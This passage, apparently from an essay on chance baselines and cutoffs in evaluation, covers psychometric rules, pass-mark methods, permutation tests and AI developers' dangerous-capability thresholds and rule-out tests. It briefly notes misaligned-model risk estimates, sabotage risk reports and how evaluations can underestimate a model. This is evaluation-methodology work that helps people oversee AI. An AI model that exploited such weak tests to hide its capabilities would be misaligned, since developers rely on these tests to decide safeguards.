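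That pattern suggests that the device is often the reason people fall short of 70%. Combaz, Chatelle and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Two Spelling Brain-Computer Interfaces*, found the same pattern in seven patients with locked-in syndrome, a condition of near-total paralysis. All seven reached 70% with a speller based on flickering lights, but only three did so with one that detects the brain's response when the desired letter flashes. People who score below 70% can also have good practical control. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface for Tetraplegics*, a participant whose single-choice accuracy was 61% controlled the application with almost no mistakes.

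Meeting a 70% criterion for usability also does little to show that accuracy is better than chance. *Recognition of Attentional States in VR Environment* gives 70% as the upper 95% limit of chance for its two-way task, using a method from *Better than random?* by Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues (2008). Luck could therefore plausibly explain scores on that task up to 70%, the level other researchers treat as the start of useful control. *EEG-Based BCI System Using Adaptive Features Extraction and Classification Procedures* repeats a warning by Billinger and colleagues that even 90% accuracy can be meaningless if one class is much more common or there are too few trials.

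Reported success rates can also be misleading if researchers use the criterion to decide whose results to include. *A systematic review of research on augmentative and alternative communication brain-computer interface systems* covers 73 studies of people with disabilities. In 45 of them, the mean or median accuracy was at least 70% in one or more conditions. But eight of the 45 had excluded people who performed poorly, 30 did not report whether they had, and only seven clearly included everyone in the average.

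### Nunnally and the 0.70 reliability rule

In psychology, 0.70 is a conventional minimum for reliability, the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. A reliability of 0.70 does not mean 70% accuracy. Researchers usually cite a 1978 textbook by the psychometrician Jum Nunnally for this cutoff. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, checked the book and found that it gives several standards rather than one.

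Nunnally wrote that a reliability of 0.70 was sufficient in the early stages of research, when using modestly reliable instruments saves time and energy. He recommended 0.80 for basic research. He set a minimum of 0.90, and a desirable standard of 0.95, where important decisions depend on a person's exact score. Lance and colleagues searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 40 articles that cited him for the 0.70 cutoff. Only four of these concerned scale development or early research. Another 26 used the cutoff in basic or applied work, for which he had recommended higher reliability.

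Two calculations illustrate Nunnally's reasons. The typical error in a score is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the reliability. At a reliability of 0.90, this error is 32% of the standard deviation, which he found frightening when decisions about individuals were at stake. At 0.70 it is 55%. A larger sample can offset this error in group averages but not in one person's score. Low reliability also shrinks correlations. If two traits truly correlate at 0.50 and each test has a reliability of 0.70, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.35.

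Measurement error has a similar effect on behavioural predictions. Suppose a script classifies the model's replies and gets 10% of them wrong at random. A predictor who is correct on 75% of the replies will then appear to be correct on 70%, because some correct predictions count as wrong and a few wrong ones count as correct.

Lance and colleagues traced a second 0.70 rule, for an index of how closely members of a group agree in their ratings. Researchers use the rule to decide whether they can average the ratings into a single score for the group. Many cite 1982 and 1984 articles by Lawrence James and colleagues, but neither article gives a cutoff. The 0.70 value seems to come from a 1987 telephone call between James and another researcher, and from a 1988 chapter in which James used it without explicitly recommending it. Baguley discusses similar rules for effect sizes, such as calling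 0.5 "medium", and warns that people come to accept without question rules that were meant as a last resort.

### Labels for agreement between raters

Evaluations of language models often depend on raters, who may be people or other models. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort the model's replies into "acts" and "asks" and agree on 90% of them. If each rater puts half of the replies in each category, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each rater puts 90% of the replies under "acts", chance agreement is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) and kappa falls to 0.44.

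In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch named ranges of kappa. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". They called the divisions clearly arbitrary and offered them as an aid to discussing their example, which was how well neurologists agreed on diagnoses of multiple sclerosis.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) reports that these are the most frequently cited thresholds in AI evaluation, and says that using them to judge whether a model is an acceptable rater is a category error. He argues that the scale came from behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority elsewhere. That is a little too strong, since kappa has the same meaning whether the raters are people or models. The labels have a different fault, which also applies to human raters, because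 "substantial" describes a range of kappa without regard to the consequences of the disagreements.

Caban's own proposal uses Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two raters. He asks for at least 0.67 in exploratory work, 0.70 when raters score safety or bias, and 0.80 when the scores are used to decide whether a system may be deployed. Like Nunnally, he sets a higher standard when more depends on the result. The figures are still conventions, and a developer can't tell from them how many harmful replies the raters will miss.

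Kappa is closer to an anchored measure than plain accuracy, because its zero point is the agreement expected by chance. But it corrects only for how often each rater uses each category. Two raters who both classify any reply with a question mark as "asks" could have a high kappa even if they misread many replies in the same way.

### How examination boards set a pass mark

Examination boards choose pass marks more systematically. One of the most widely used procedures is the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Experts judge each question instead of setting one figure for the whole paper.

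The board first recruits a panel of judges who know the subject and the work that the examination qualifies candidates to do. The panel agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who knows just enough to deserve to pass. For each question, each judge then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. Judges may find it easier to imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would do so.

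Here are the estimates of three judges for a five-question test.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | 3.55 | 3.30 | 3.50 | 3.45 |

Each judge's total is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate. The average of the three totals is 3.45 out of 5, or 69%, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. In practice, the judges often discuss the questions they disagree on most, look at how earlier candidates did, and revise their estimates before the board sets the pass mark. If next year's questions are harder, the estimates and the pass mark both fall.

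Having a panel of experts set the pass mark suits an examination because the questions sample a syllabus that candidates are supposed to know. Experts can say with some authority how much of it a candidate needs to know to pass. Their judgement is fallible, and another panel might set a different mark, but the mark is at least based on a standard that people can discuss.

The method does not include an estimate of how someone without the knowledge would do. A person who guessed every answer would get at least four of the five questions right 19% of the time if they were true-or-false, and 1.6% of the time if each had four options. Judges who think only about what the borderline candidate knows could give the same estimates in both cases. Examination boards can usually accept this because real examinations are long enough to make a pass by pure guessing very unlikely.

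Guessing well is a much larger problem in behavioural prediction. A panel might decide that someone who barely understands the model should be right in 70% of the 50 scenarios. The researcher's pass mark of 35 would then be better justified, but the constant guess would still reach it in almost one test in four. There would be little point in having the panel instead estimate how an uninformed observer would do on each scenario, since the researcher could ask some uninformed observers to make predictions and score them.

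### From fixed to simulated cutoffs

Researchers who use structural equation models have partly replaced round-number cutoffs with measured reference points. Such a model is a set of proposed relations among variables, for example that three underlying abilities explain the scores on 15 tests. Researchers use fit indices to judge how well the model matches the data. Several of these indices run from about 0 to 1, with higher values for a better fit.

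For years, the usual cutoff for model fit was 0.90, which researchers credited to a 1980 article by Peter Bentler and Douglas Bonett. According to Lance and colleagues, Bentler and Bonett wrote only that, in their experience, models below 0.90 can usually be improved substantially. It doesn't follow that a model above 0.90 is good. Yet of 32 later articles that used the cutoff, 22 credited Bentler and Bonett with the idea that models above it fit well, and only two reported their remark accurately.

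Li-tze Hu and Bentler used simulation rather than experience to choose cutoffs in two studies published in 1998 and 1999. They generated artificial data from a known model, then fitted both the correct model and versions with deliberate errors to see which cutoffs would accept the correct model and reject the wrong ones. For several indices, including the widely used comparative fit index, they suggested a cutoff close to 0.95.

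But their simulations covered only a narrow range of models, mainly one with 15 variables strongly linked to three underlying factors. When the links are weaker, the same error lowers the fit index less, so a seriously wrong model can pass. Many researchers nonetheless adopted 0.95 as a general rule. Lance and colleagues note that critics warned against this as early as 2004.

Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf's method of dynamic cutoffs, published in *Psychological Methods* in 2023, repeats the simulation for each new study, using the researcher's own model and sample size. A program generates many datasets as if the model were correct, fits the model to each, and records the fit index. It then adds a relation to the model, generates new datasets from this version, and fits the original model to them. The results form one distribution of the index for a correct model and another for a model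 with a known error. The program looks for a cutoff that rejects at least 95% of the wrong fits and no more than 5% of the correct ones. If the distributions overlap too much, it reports that no such cutoff exists.

The same approach would have helped the researcher with her 50 scenarios. The wrong model corresponds to the constant guess, and the correct model to someone with a true accuracy of 75%. No pass mark on 50 scenarios keeps both the false pass rate and the miss rate at 5% or less, so she would have learned from a dynamic procedure that she needed to write more scenarios before choosing a mark.

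Cutoffs set by simulation still depend partly on convention. McNeish and Wolf had to decide how large an error a model may contain before a cutoff should reject it, just as the researcher would have to justify 75%. But readers who disagree with that decision can change it and run the simulation again.

### How often benchmarks report uncertainty

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. Only about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without either, readers can't tell whether a lead of a few points over another model is due to luck.

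In a more recent survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, Caban found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban and three language models classified the papers independently and mostly agreed on this point, with an alpha of 0.83. They agreed less on the broader question of whether each paper had used a suitable measure, and their estimates of the share without one ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so these shares can't be applied to the whole field.

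Uncertainty estimates would not be enough without a measured baseline. Caban cites an audit of agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. A developer could report a score of 40% on those tasks with a narrow confidence interval, and readers would still not know that an agent that does nothing scores almost as well.

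## Thresholds that decide how a model is released

AI developers also set thresholds on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon. Reaching one is a reason for stronger safeguards rather than a success. These tests measure what a model can do, not how well someone predicts its behaviour, but developers need to justify the thresholds in the same way.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its rules for releasing models in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until early 2026, the policy linked dangerous abilities to AI Safety Levels, or sets of required protections. A model needed level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It needed level 4 if it could substantially help a state weapons programme.

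Anthropic publishes its test results for each major model in a system card. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A low enough score on a rule-out test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a high score on a rule-in test is evidence that it has the ability. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests.

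### Three thresholds for Claude Opus 4

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4's result | Basis for the number | Measured baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people plan how to acquire a biological weapon | At most 2.8 times the control group's score for acceptable risk; at least 5 times for significant added risk | 2.53 times | Anthropic's analysis of the threat | Control group with internet access only |
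| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | Above the threshold | Average score of human experts | The experts' scores |
| 42 hard software problems | More than 50% | 39.5% | "A majority" of tasks that take a junior engineer 2–8 hours | None |

The virology threshold had the clearest basis because the test's makers had measured how well experts do. But it was of little use in the decision because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed it. Anthropic considered the test saturated: scores were too high to rule anything out.

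Anthropic based the software threshold on the wording of its policy. It turned "a majority" into 50% and applied that to problems estimated to take a person more than an hour, although the policy was about tasks of two to eight hours. It reported no score for engineers on the same problems.

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 group's score was 2.53 times the control group's, which was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable. But Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger and released Opus 4 with level 3 protections as a precaution. Sonnet 4 needed only level 2 protections, as its group scored 1.70 times as high as the control group.

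That caution was justified, because the trial was too small to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. Anthropic reported averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group, each with a margin of 13 points. If that margin is the spread among individual participants, and each group had nine people, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the margin of error on the average, the interval is wider.

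Anthropic set two thresholds for each of two long biology tasks. A score below 50% ruled out the ability being tested, and a score above 80% ruled it in. A score in between called for more evaluation, much like the undecided verdict discussed earlier. Anthropic gave no reason for either figure. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

Crossing a threshold did not always trigger a consequence by itself. Anthropic had set the limit for one programming task at success in 20% of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 (33%). Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the ability. This was logically sound, since failing to rule out an ability does not prove that a model has it, but it meant that the decision had to rest on other evidence.

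### The dangerous error in a rule-out test

A developer who wants to release a model benefits from a test that misses dangerous abilities, just as a researcher who wants her predictions to pass benefits from a lenient one. A dangerous model that scores too low will be released with weak safeguards, so the most important property of a rule-out test is its power to detect a model with the dangerous ability.

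To estimate how often a model with the ability would score below the threshold, the developer needs a positive control, meaning scores from people or models known to have the ability. Scores from guessing don't help. Experts can serve as the control, but their average score is not a safe threshold. A model exactly as good as the average expert would score below it about half the time, so a score just under the expert average of 22.1% would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

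Small tests have low power here too. A model that could solve half of all comparable software problems would still have up to a 9% chance of scoring 39.5% or less on a set of 42. Running the same problems ten times, as Anthropic did, does not remove the luck in which problems the set contains.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it a poor scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled performance on one test. A score from the standard scaffold would have understated what the model could do for someone with a better one.

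### From thresholds to overall risk

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds that Anthropic had set for ruling out automated AI research. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, relying mainly on impressions of its work on long tasks and a survey of 16 employees. None of the employees thought it could do so with existing or near-future tools, though some thought it could with a powerful enough scaffold.

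The survey covered abilities that short tests miss, but its error rate is unknown because nobody has measured how employees would answer about a model that could replace a researcher. The employees also worked for the company that wanted to release the model they were assessing. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports to the standard required for more dangerous models, so that compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgement.

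Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy the same month. The company must still address whether a model crosses the listed thresholds, but it now puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk and less on ruling abilities in or out. In the first system card under the new policy, for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated many of the objective tests. That left it relying on trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from staff, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable. It also noted that exactly how a model is judged against a threshold matters less once the safeguards are already in place.

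In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 replaced many of the old thresholds with "benchmarks of notable capability". Anthropic had previously taken a score above 80% on the two long biology tasks to show that a model had the ability being tested, but now treated such a score only as notable. Opus 4.8 scored 77% on one task and 89% on the other. Anthropic based its overall verdict on a comparison with Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had already assessed with experts and human trials. It also stopped reporting results from its automated AI research tasks, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

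Some of the new benchmarks had better baselines than the old thresholds had. For a task in modelling and designing biological sequences, Anthropic compared the model with the 75th percentile and the best of 57 skilled people who had taken the same test. Opus 4.8 fell short of the 75th percentile in design but passed the 90th in prediction.

Opus 4.8 also beat Mythos Preview at prediction, which did not fit the verdict that it was no more dangerous than that model. Anthropic added a measure limited to the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 did worse, and argued that only those sequences would matter in practice. The argument is plausible, and Anthropic reported both results, but a measure added to explain an unwelcome result is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance.

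An overall assessment can take account of evidence that nobody anticipated when setting thresholds. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### A numerical threshold under dispute

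One important threshold is still numerical. Anthropic's policy requires the company to act if AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of progress take one. In November 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR published an estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

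In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. The policy applies to acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects.

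Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 itself should have counted as crossing the threshold. He cites an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and objects that these figures don't rule out a doubling. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also thought the threshold had probably been crossed.

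The case is less clear than Mowshowitz suggests, because the threshold applies only to acceleration caused by AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If that share applies to the estimate of 1.88, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and the upper end of the interval falls to just over 2. Mowshowitz is still right that a best guess below 2 does not rule out a doubling.

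His complaint about the biological and cyber tests is harder to answer. Scores rise with each model, Anthropic decides that they are not yet high enough, and he asks what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic said in 2025 that some weapons-related thresholds are too sensitive to publish, but that it shares its full assessment with outside testers. That is a good reason to keep particular tests secret, but it means the public cannot check Anthropic's conclusion.

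Secrecy also affects the research threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speedup in detail would help other developers go faster, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

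### Whether to fix the number in advance

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide to building safety evaluations, recommends setting thresholds while the evaluation is being designed. The designers then have to work out which result would change a decision. It also makes it harder for a company that earns money from releases to reinterpret an inconvenient score.

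A change in Anthropic's policy illustrates the second concern. One threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" capable groups to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met a very literal reading of that wording, because they made such groups more productive in general. It then reworded the threshold to cover models that can substitute for scarce world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a clarification and said its earlier verdicts would hold under either wording. That may be true, but outsiders could more easily judge whether the change clarified the threshold or weakened it if a dated, measurable criterion had already been in place.

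The main argument against relying on fixed thresholds is that models outgrow the tests. Designers may also have no sound basis for choosing a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was unclear where to set the passing score for a set of creative biology questions. It treated a result similar to an earlier model's as weak evidence that the danger had not grown. Anthropic also pointed out that under this kind of comparison, a series of small increases, each acceptable next to the last, can add up to a large one.

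OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 combined preset scores with judgement. Reaching a preset score on an automated test indicated that a model might have crossed a capability threshold, and OpenAI could follow up with expert testing or human trials. An internal safety group then made a recommendation to the company's leaders. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system had met the threshold, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. A preset score used this way only has to be low enough to catch dangerous models, because a false alarm leads only to further study.

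### From a score to a harm

A null distribution cannot show how much help from a model is too much. If the margins in the planning trial measure the spread among participants, even Sonnet 4's 17-point advantage over the control group is statistically significant. In that case, a rule based on statistical significance would have triggered level 3 protections for both models, although Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them.

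To choose a threshold by the harm that errors would cause, as in the earlier example of the developer buying predictions, Anthropic would have to estimate how a score translates into harm. The added harm depends on how many people try, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much damage a success does. Suppose a model multiplies the chance of success by 2.5. It adds 1.5 successes per million attempts if the original chance was one in a million, and 1,500 if it was one in a thousand. A threshold stated as a ratio is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the real-world base rate.

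Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. A written plan also doesn't show practical skill, access to materials or persistence. Anthropic's thresholds of 2.8 and 5 are therefore only as reliable as the assumptions connecting a plan to an attack.

A measured baseline is still essential, because evaluators need to know how much harm the model adds. Without the control group, the 63% score of people using Opus 4 could have come from information they would have found online anyway. The baseline also has to predate today's models. If the control group could use them, each new model would appear to add little, even if AI as a whole had made an attack much easier. Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, and OpenAI's 2025 framework used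 those of 2021.

The upper threshold was also flawed. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, and no model could have reached the 5-times mark that stood for significant added risk. The alternative mark, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Both marks required the control group to score 20% or less, which a pilot study without any model could have checked.

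## Measuring the null with shuffled labels and control tasks

To calculate a false pass rate with the binomial formula, researchers need to know the accuracy expected under the null hypothesis. That accuracy is obvious for a coin-flipper, but researchers can't calculate it for a probe with thousands of inputs or for a researcher who tried several theories before settling on one. They have to measure it instead, either by shuffling the labels to break the link between the predictions and the behaviour, or by running the same test on something that lacks the claimed knowledge.

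### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how well a predictor would score if the outcomes had nothing to do with its predictions. It has six steps.

1. Decide which outcomes may be exchanged. If the null hypothesis is true, every arrangement the shuffle can produce should be equally likely. When scenarios come in sets of five rewordings, for example, whole sets have to move together.
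2. Shuffle the outcomes within those limits.
3. Rerun every part of the analysis that uses the outcomes, including training, the choice of settings and the choice of the best result.
4. Score the predictions against the shuffled outcomes, in the same way as the real ones.
5. Repeat this many times. The scores form the null distribution, and the real score has a percentile in it.
6. Calculate p = (number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1).

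Suppose the researcher predicted "acts" for 33 of her 50 scenarios and "asks" for the other 17. The model acted in 25 of the 33 and asked in 10 of the 17, so 35 of her predictions were correct. She writes the model's 50 choices on cards, shuffles them, deals one to each scenario and counts the matches again. If she does this 9,999 times, about 183 of the shuffled scores will be 35 or higher, so p is about (183 + 1) ÷ (9,999 + 1), or 0.018. About 7% of shuffles reach 33, the next possible score down, so 35 is the lowest score that passes at the 5% level.

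The formula adds one to the numerator and denominator because the real arrangement of the labels is one of the possible arrangements. Otherwise, a score above every shuffled score would have a p-value of zero, which would imply that chance could never produce it. More shuffles also make the p-value more precise. Near 0.05, its standard error is about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.002 with 10,000.

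The third step matters most when a predictor learns from the same items that test it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as a message with an unkind purpose. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases. He then trained a probe to predict whether the model would ask one, using its activations just before it began to answer. The probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could fit its training data perfectly whether or not they contained a signal.

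Jalal-Kamali divided the examples into five groups and scored the probe on each group after training it on the other four. He chose the probe's settings using a further split within the training data. For each layer he tested, he shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole procedure each time. From layer 16 onwards, the real accuracy was higher than all 200 shuffled scores, which gives a p-value of 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.005.

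If the test data played no part in building the predictor, the null can be measured by shuffling the test labels without retraining the predictor. In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) recorded a person's brain activity while he silently said the digits 0 to 9. They trained a small neural network to identify the digit, and it was right in 22.6% of 1,000 test trials. They then kept its predictions fixed and shuffled the test labels 100,000 times. The 99th percentile of the shuffled scores was 12.2%, so 12.3% was the lowest accuracy that would pass at the 1% level. No shuffle reached 22.6%, which is very strong evidence that the recordings contain some information about the digit.

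### What a shuffle leaves in place

Shuffling changes which scenario each outcome belongs to, but not how common the outcomes are. Suppose a predictor says "acts" in a share q of scenarios and the model acts in a share p. After a shuffle, both say "acts" in a share qp on average, and both say "asks" in a share (1 − q)(1 − p). The expected accuracy is therefore

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If p and q are both 64%, the formula gives about 54%. The researcher said "acts" in 66% of scenarios, which also gives about 54%. But the value rises the more often a predictor names the more common option. Someone who always says "acts" has a q of 1 and scores 64%.

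Machine-learning researchers call this constant guess the majority-class baseline. Its p-value in a permutation test is 1, because it gets the same 32 right however the outcomes are shuffled. This is correct, since a constant guess has no information about individual scenarios. But a predictor can score significantly better than the shuffles and still be less accurate than a constant guess. On 200 scenarios with the same base rate, someone who says "acts" half the time and scores 60% has a p-value of about 0.003, but always saying "acts" would have scored 64%.

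The majority class should come from earlier data, because picking it after seeing the results uses information that no real predictor had. Even if the model were equally likely to act or ask, the more common option in a set of 50 scenarios would appear about 28 times on average, or 56%.

Another remedy is to report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each outcome. A constant guess is always right on one outcome and never on the other, so it scores 50% whatever the base rate. The researcher was right on 25 of the 32 scenarios where the model acted (78%) and 10 of the 18 where it asked (56%), so her balanced accuracy is 67%.

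The test begins with a choice of what to exchange, and that choice determines which claim the result can support. Suppose the researcher predicted "asks" for exactly the 17 scenarios that involve deleting something. Her predictions then depend only on the type of request, so if she shuffles outcomes only among requests of the same type, every shuffle also scores 35.

| Comparison | What a low p-value would support | p-value for 35 out of 50 |
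|---|---|---|
| All outcomes shuffled | She has some information about individual scenarios | 0.018 |
| Constant guess on the same scenarios, by the exact McNemar test | She predicts better than the base rate alone | 0.31 |
| Outcomes shuffled within each type of request | She can distinguish scenarios of the same type | 1 |

In the second row, her predictions differ from the constant guess only on the 17 scenarios where she said "asks". She is right in 10 of them and the constant guess is right in 7, which is little better than an even split.

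### Simulating an unrelated preference

Shuffling individual outcomes can be unrealistic when the outcomes depend on one another. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked models to choose between pairs of names, numbers or fictional cities, then checked whether features of the items predicted the choices. One feature was the number of soft "bouba" sounds in a name, which amounts to a simple behavioural prediction that the model will pick the name with more of them.

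Each set of about 200 items gave about 200 pairs. Blumer and colleagues presented every pair in both orders with 50 differently worded questions, which made about 20,000 comparisons per set. If these were independent, even a win rate of 51% would be statistically significant. But a model that favours the name Olivia for some reason unrelated to its sounds will tend to choose it every time, and each win will be counted as evidence that the sounds matter.

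To measure the null, Blumer and colleagues ranked the items in a random order of preference and used that ranking to decide every pair. They recorded how often each feature appeared to win, and repeated the whole procedure 25,000 times. This simulates a model with firm preferences that are unrelated to the feature.

One such random order gave the bouba feature a win rate of 0.58, while the five real models ranged from 0.53 to 0.62. With 200 pairs and no ties, about 95% of random orders should give a win rate between 0.42 and 0.58. Four of the models were therefore only slightly outside the range expected from an unrelated preference, and one was inside it. The evidence that the models prefer larger numbers is much stronger, with win rates of 0.70 to 0.79. Both results would have looked overwhelming if they had been compared with 0.50 and all 20,000 comparisons had been counted.

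### The best of many attempts

Testing several prompts, probes or layers and keeping the best result raises the false pass rate, as in the earlier example of five hypotheses, so that result needs a higher baseline than one from a single attempt.

The baseline follows from the binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer of n items right. If t guessers are independent, the probability that all of them get k or fewer right is F(k) multiplied by itself t times, or F(k)ᵗ. The best score is exactly k with probability F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ, so the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

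(1 ÷ n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], added up for every k from 0 to n.

The next table applies this to tests of 50 scenarios.

| Independent attempts | Expected best score, 50% null | Expected best score, 64% null |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 (50%) | 32.0 (64%) |
| 10 | 30.4 (61%) | 37.1 (74%) |
| 100 | 33.8 (68%) | 40.2 (80%) |

With ten attempts, a researcher whose theories are no better than a constant guess should expect her best score to be above 70%.

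Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, introduced this expected maximum as a baseline for choosing prompts. On a two-way task with 100 examples, trying ten prompts raises the baseline from 50% to 57.5%. They tested six small language models on 16 tasks, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 288 experiments. In each, they tried up to 200 sets of worked examples and kept the best result.

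The best prompt beat the ordinary chance rate in 255 experiments but beat the maximum baseline in only 199. In the other 56 (22%), it did no better than the best of an equal number of random guessers would on average. These cases were concentrated in difficult tasks, with formal fallacies and language identification accounting for 24 of them.

Yauney and Mimno also checked whether the maximum baseline predicts performance on new data. They chose a prompt using three quarters of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The maximum baseline predicted whether the prompt would beat chance on the new data with an overall accuracy of 0.79, slightly below the ordinary baseline's 0.82. But it gave fewer false positives, so a prompt that beat it was more likely to beat chance on the new data than one that beat the ordinary baseline.

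The maximum baseline had a smaller effect on published results. Yauney and Mimno reanalysed three sets of experiments by other researchers and found that between 3% and 10% of the results above ordinary chance fell below the maximum baseline. Readers can make this comparison only if a paper gives the number of attempts. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023, three reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number.

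The expected maximum is an average, so about half of searches that rely on luck alone will exceed it. To keep the false pass rate at or below 5%, the pass mark k has to satisfy 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ ≤ 0.05. With 50 scenarios, ten attempts and a 64% null, the lowest such pass mark is 41 correct predictions, compared with 38 for one attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Two prompts that differ by a few words will usually be right on the same items, so their best score will exceed their average by less than the formula implies. A permutation test can account for this. After each shuffle, the evaluator reruns every attempt on the same shuffled labels and records only the highest score. The evaluator then compares the real maximum with the distribution of these shuffled maximums, which already reflects any similarity among the attempts.

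Jalal-Kamali tested every fourth layer of an 80-layer network, 20 in all, and calculated a separate p-value for each. The simplest correction for choosing the best layer is to multiply its p-value by 20, which raises 0.005 to 0.1. The result is then no longer significant, but only because 200 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.005. Recording the highest accuracy across all layers after each shuffle would have avoided this problem without extra computation, provided the same shuffle was used at every layer.

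### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels have no pattern for a probe to learn, but real labels usually have several, and a powerful probe may learn one that has little to do with the claim. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with labels that are meaningless but learnable.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes trained to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. They drew the random labels from the real frequencies so that the base rates matched. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word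 and memorising its label.

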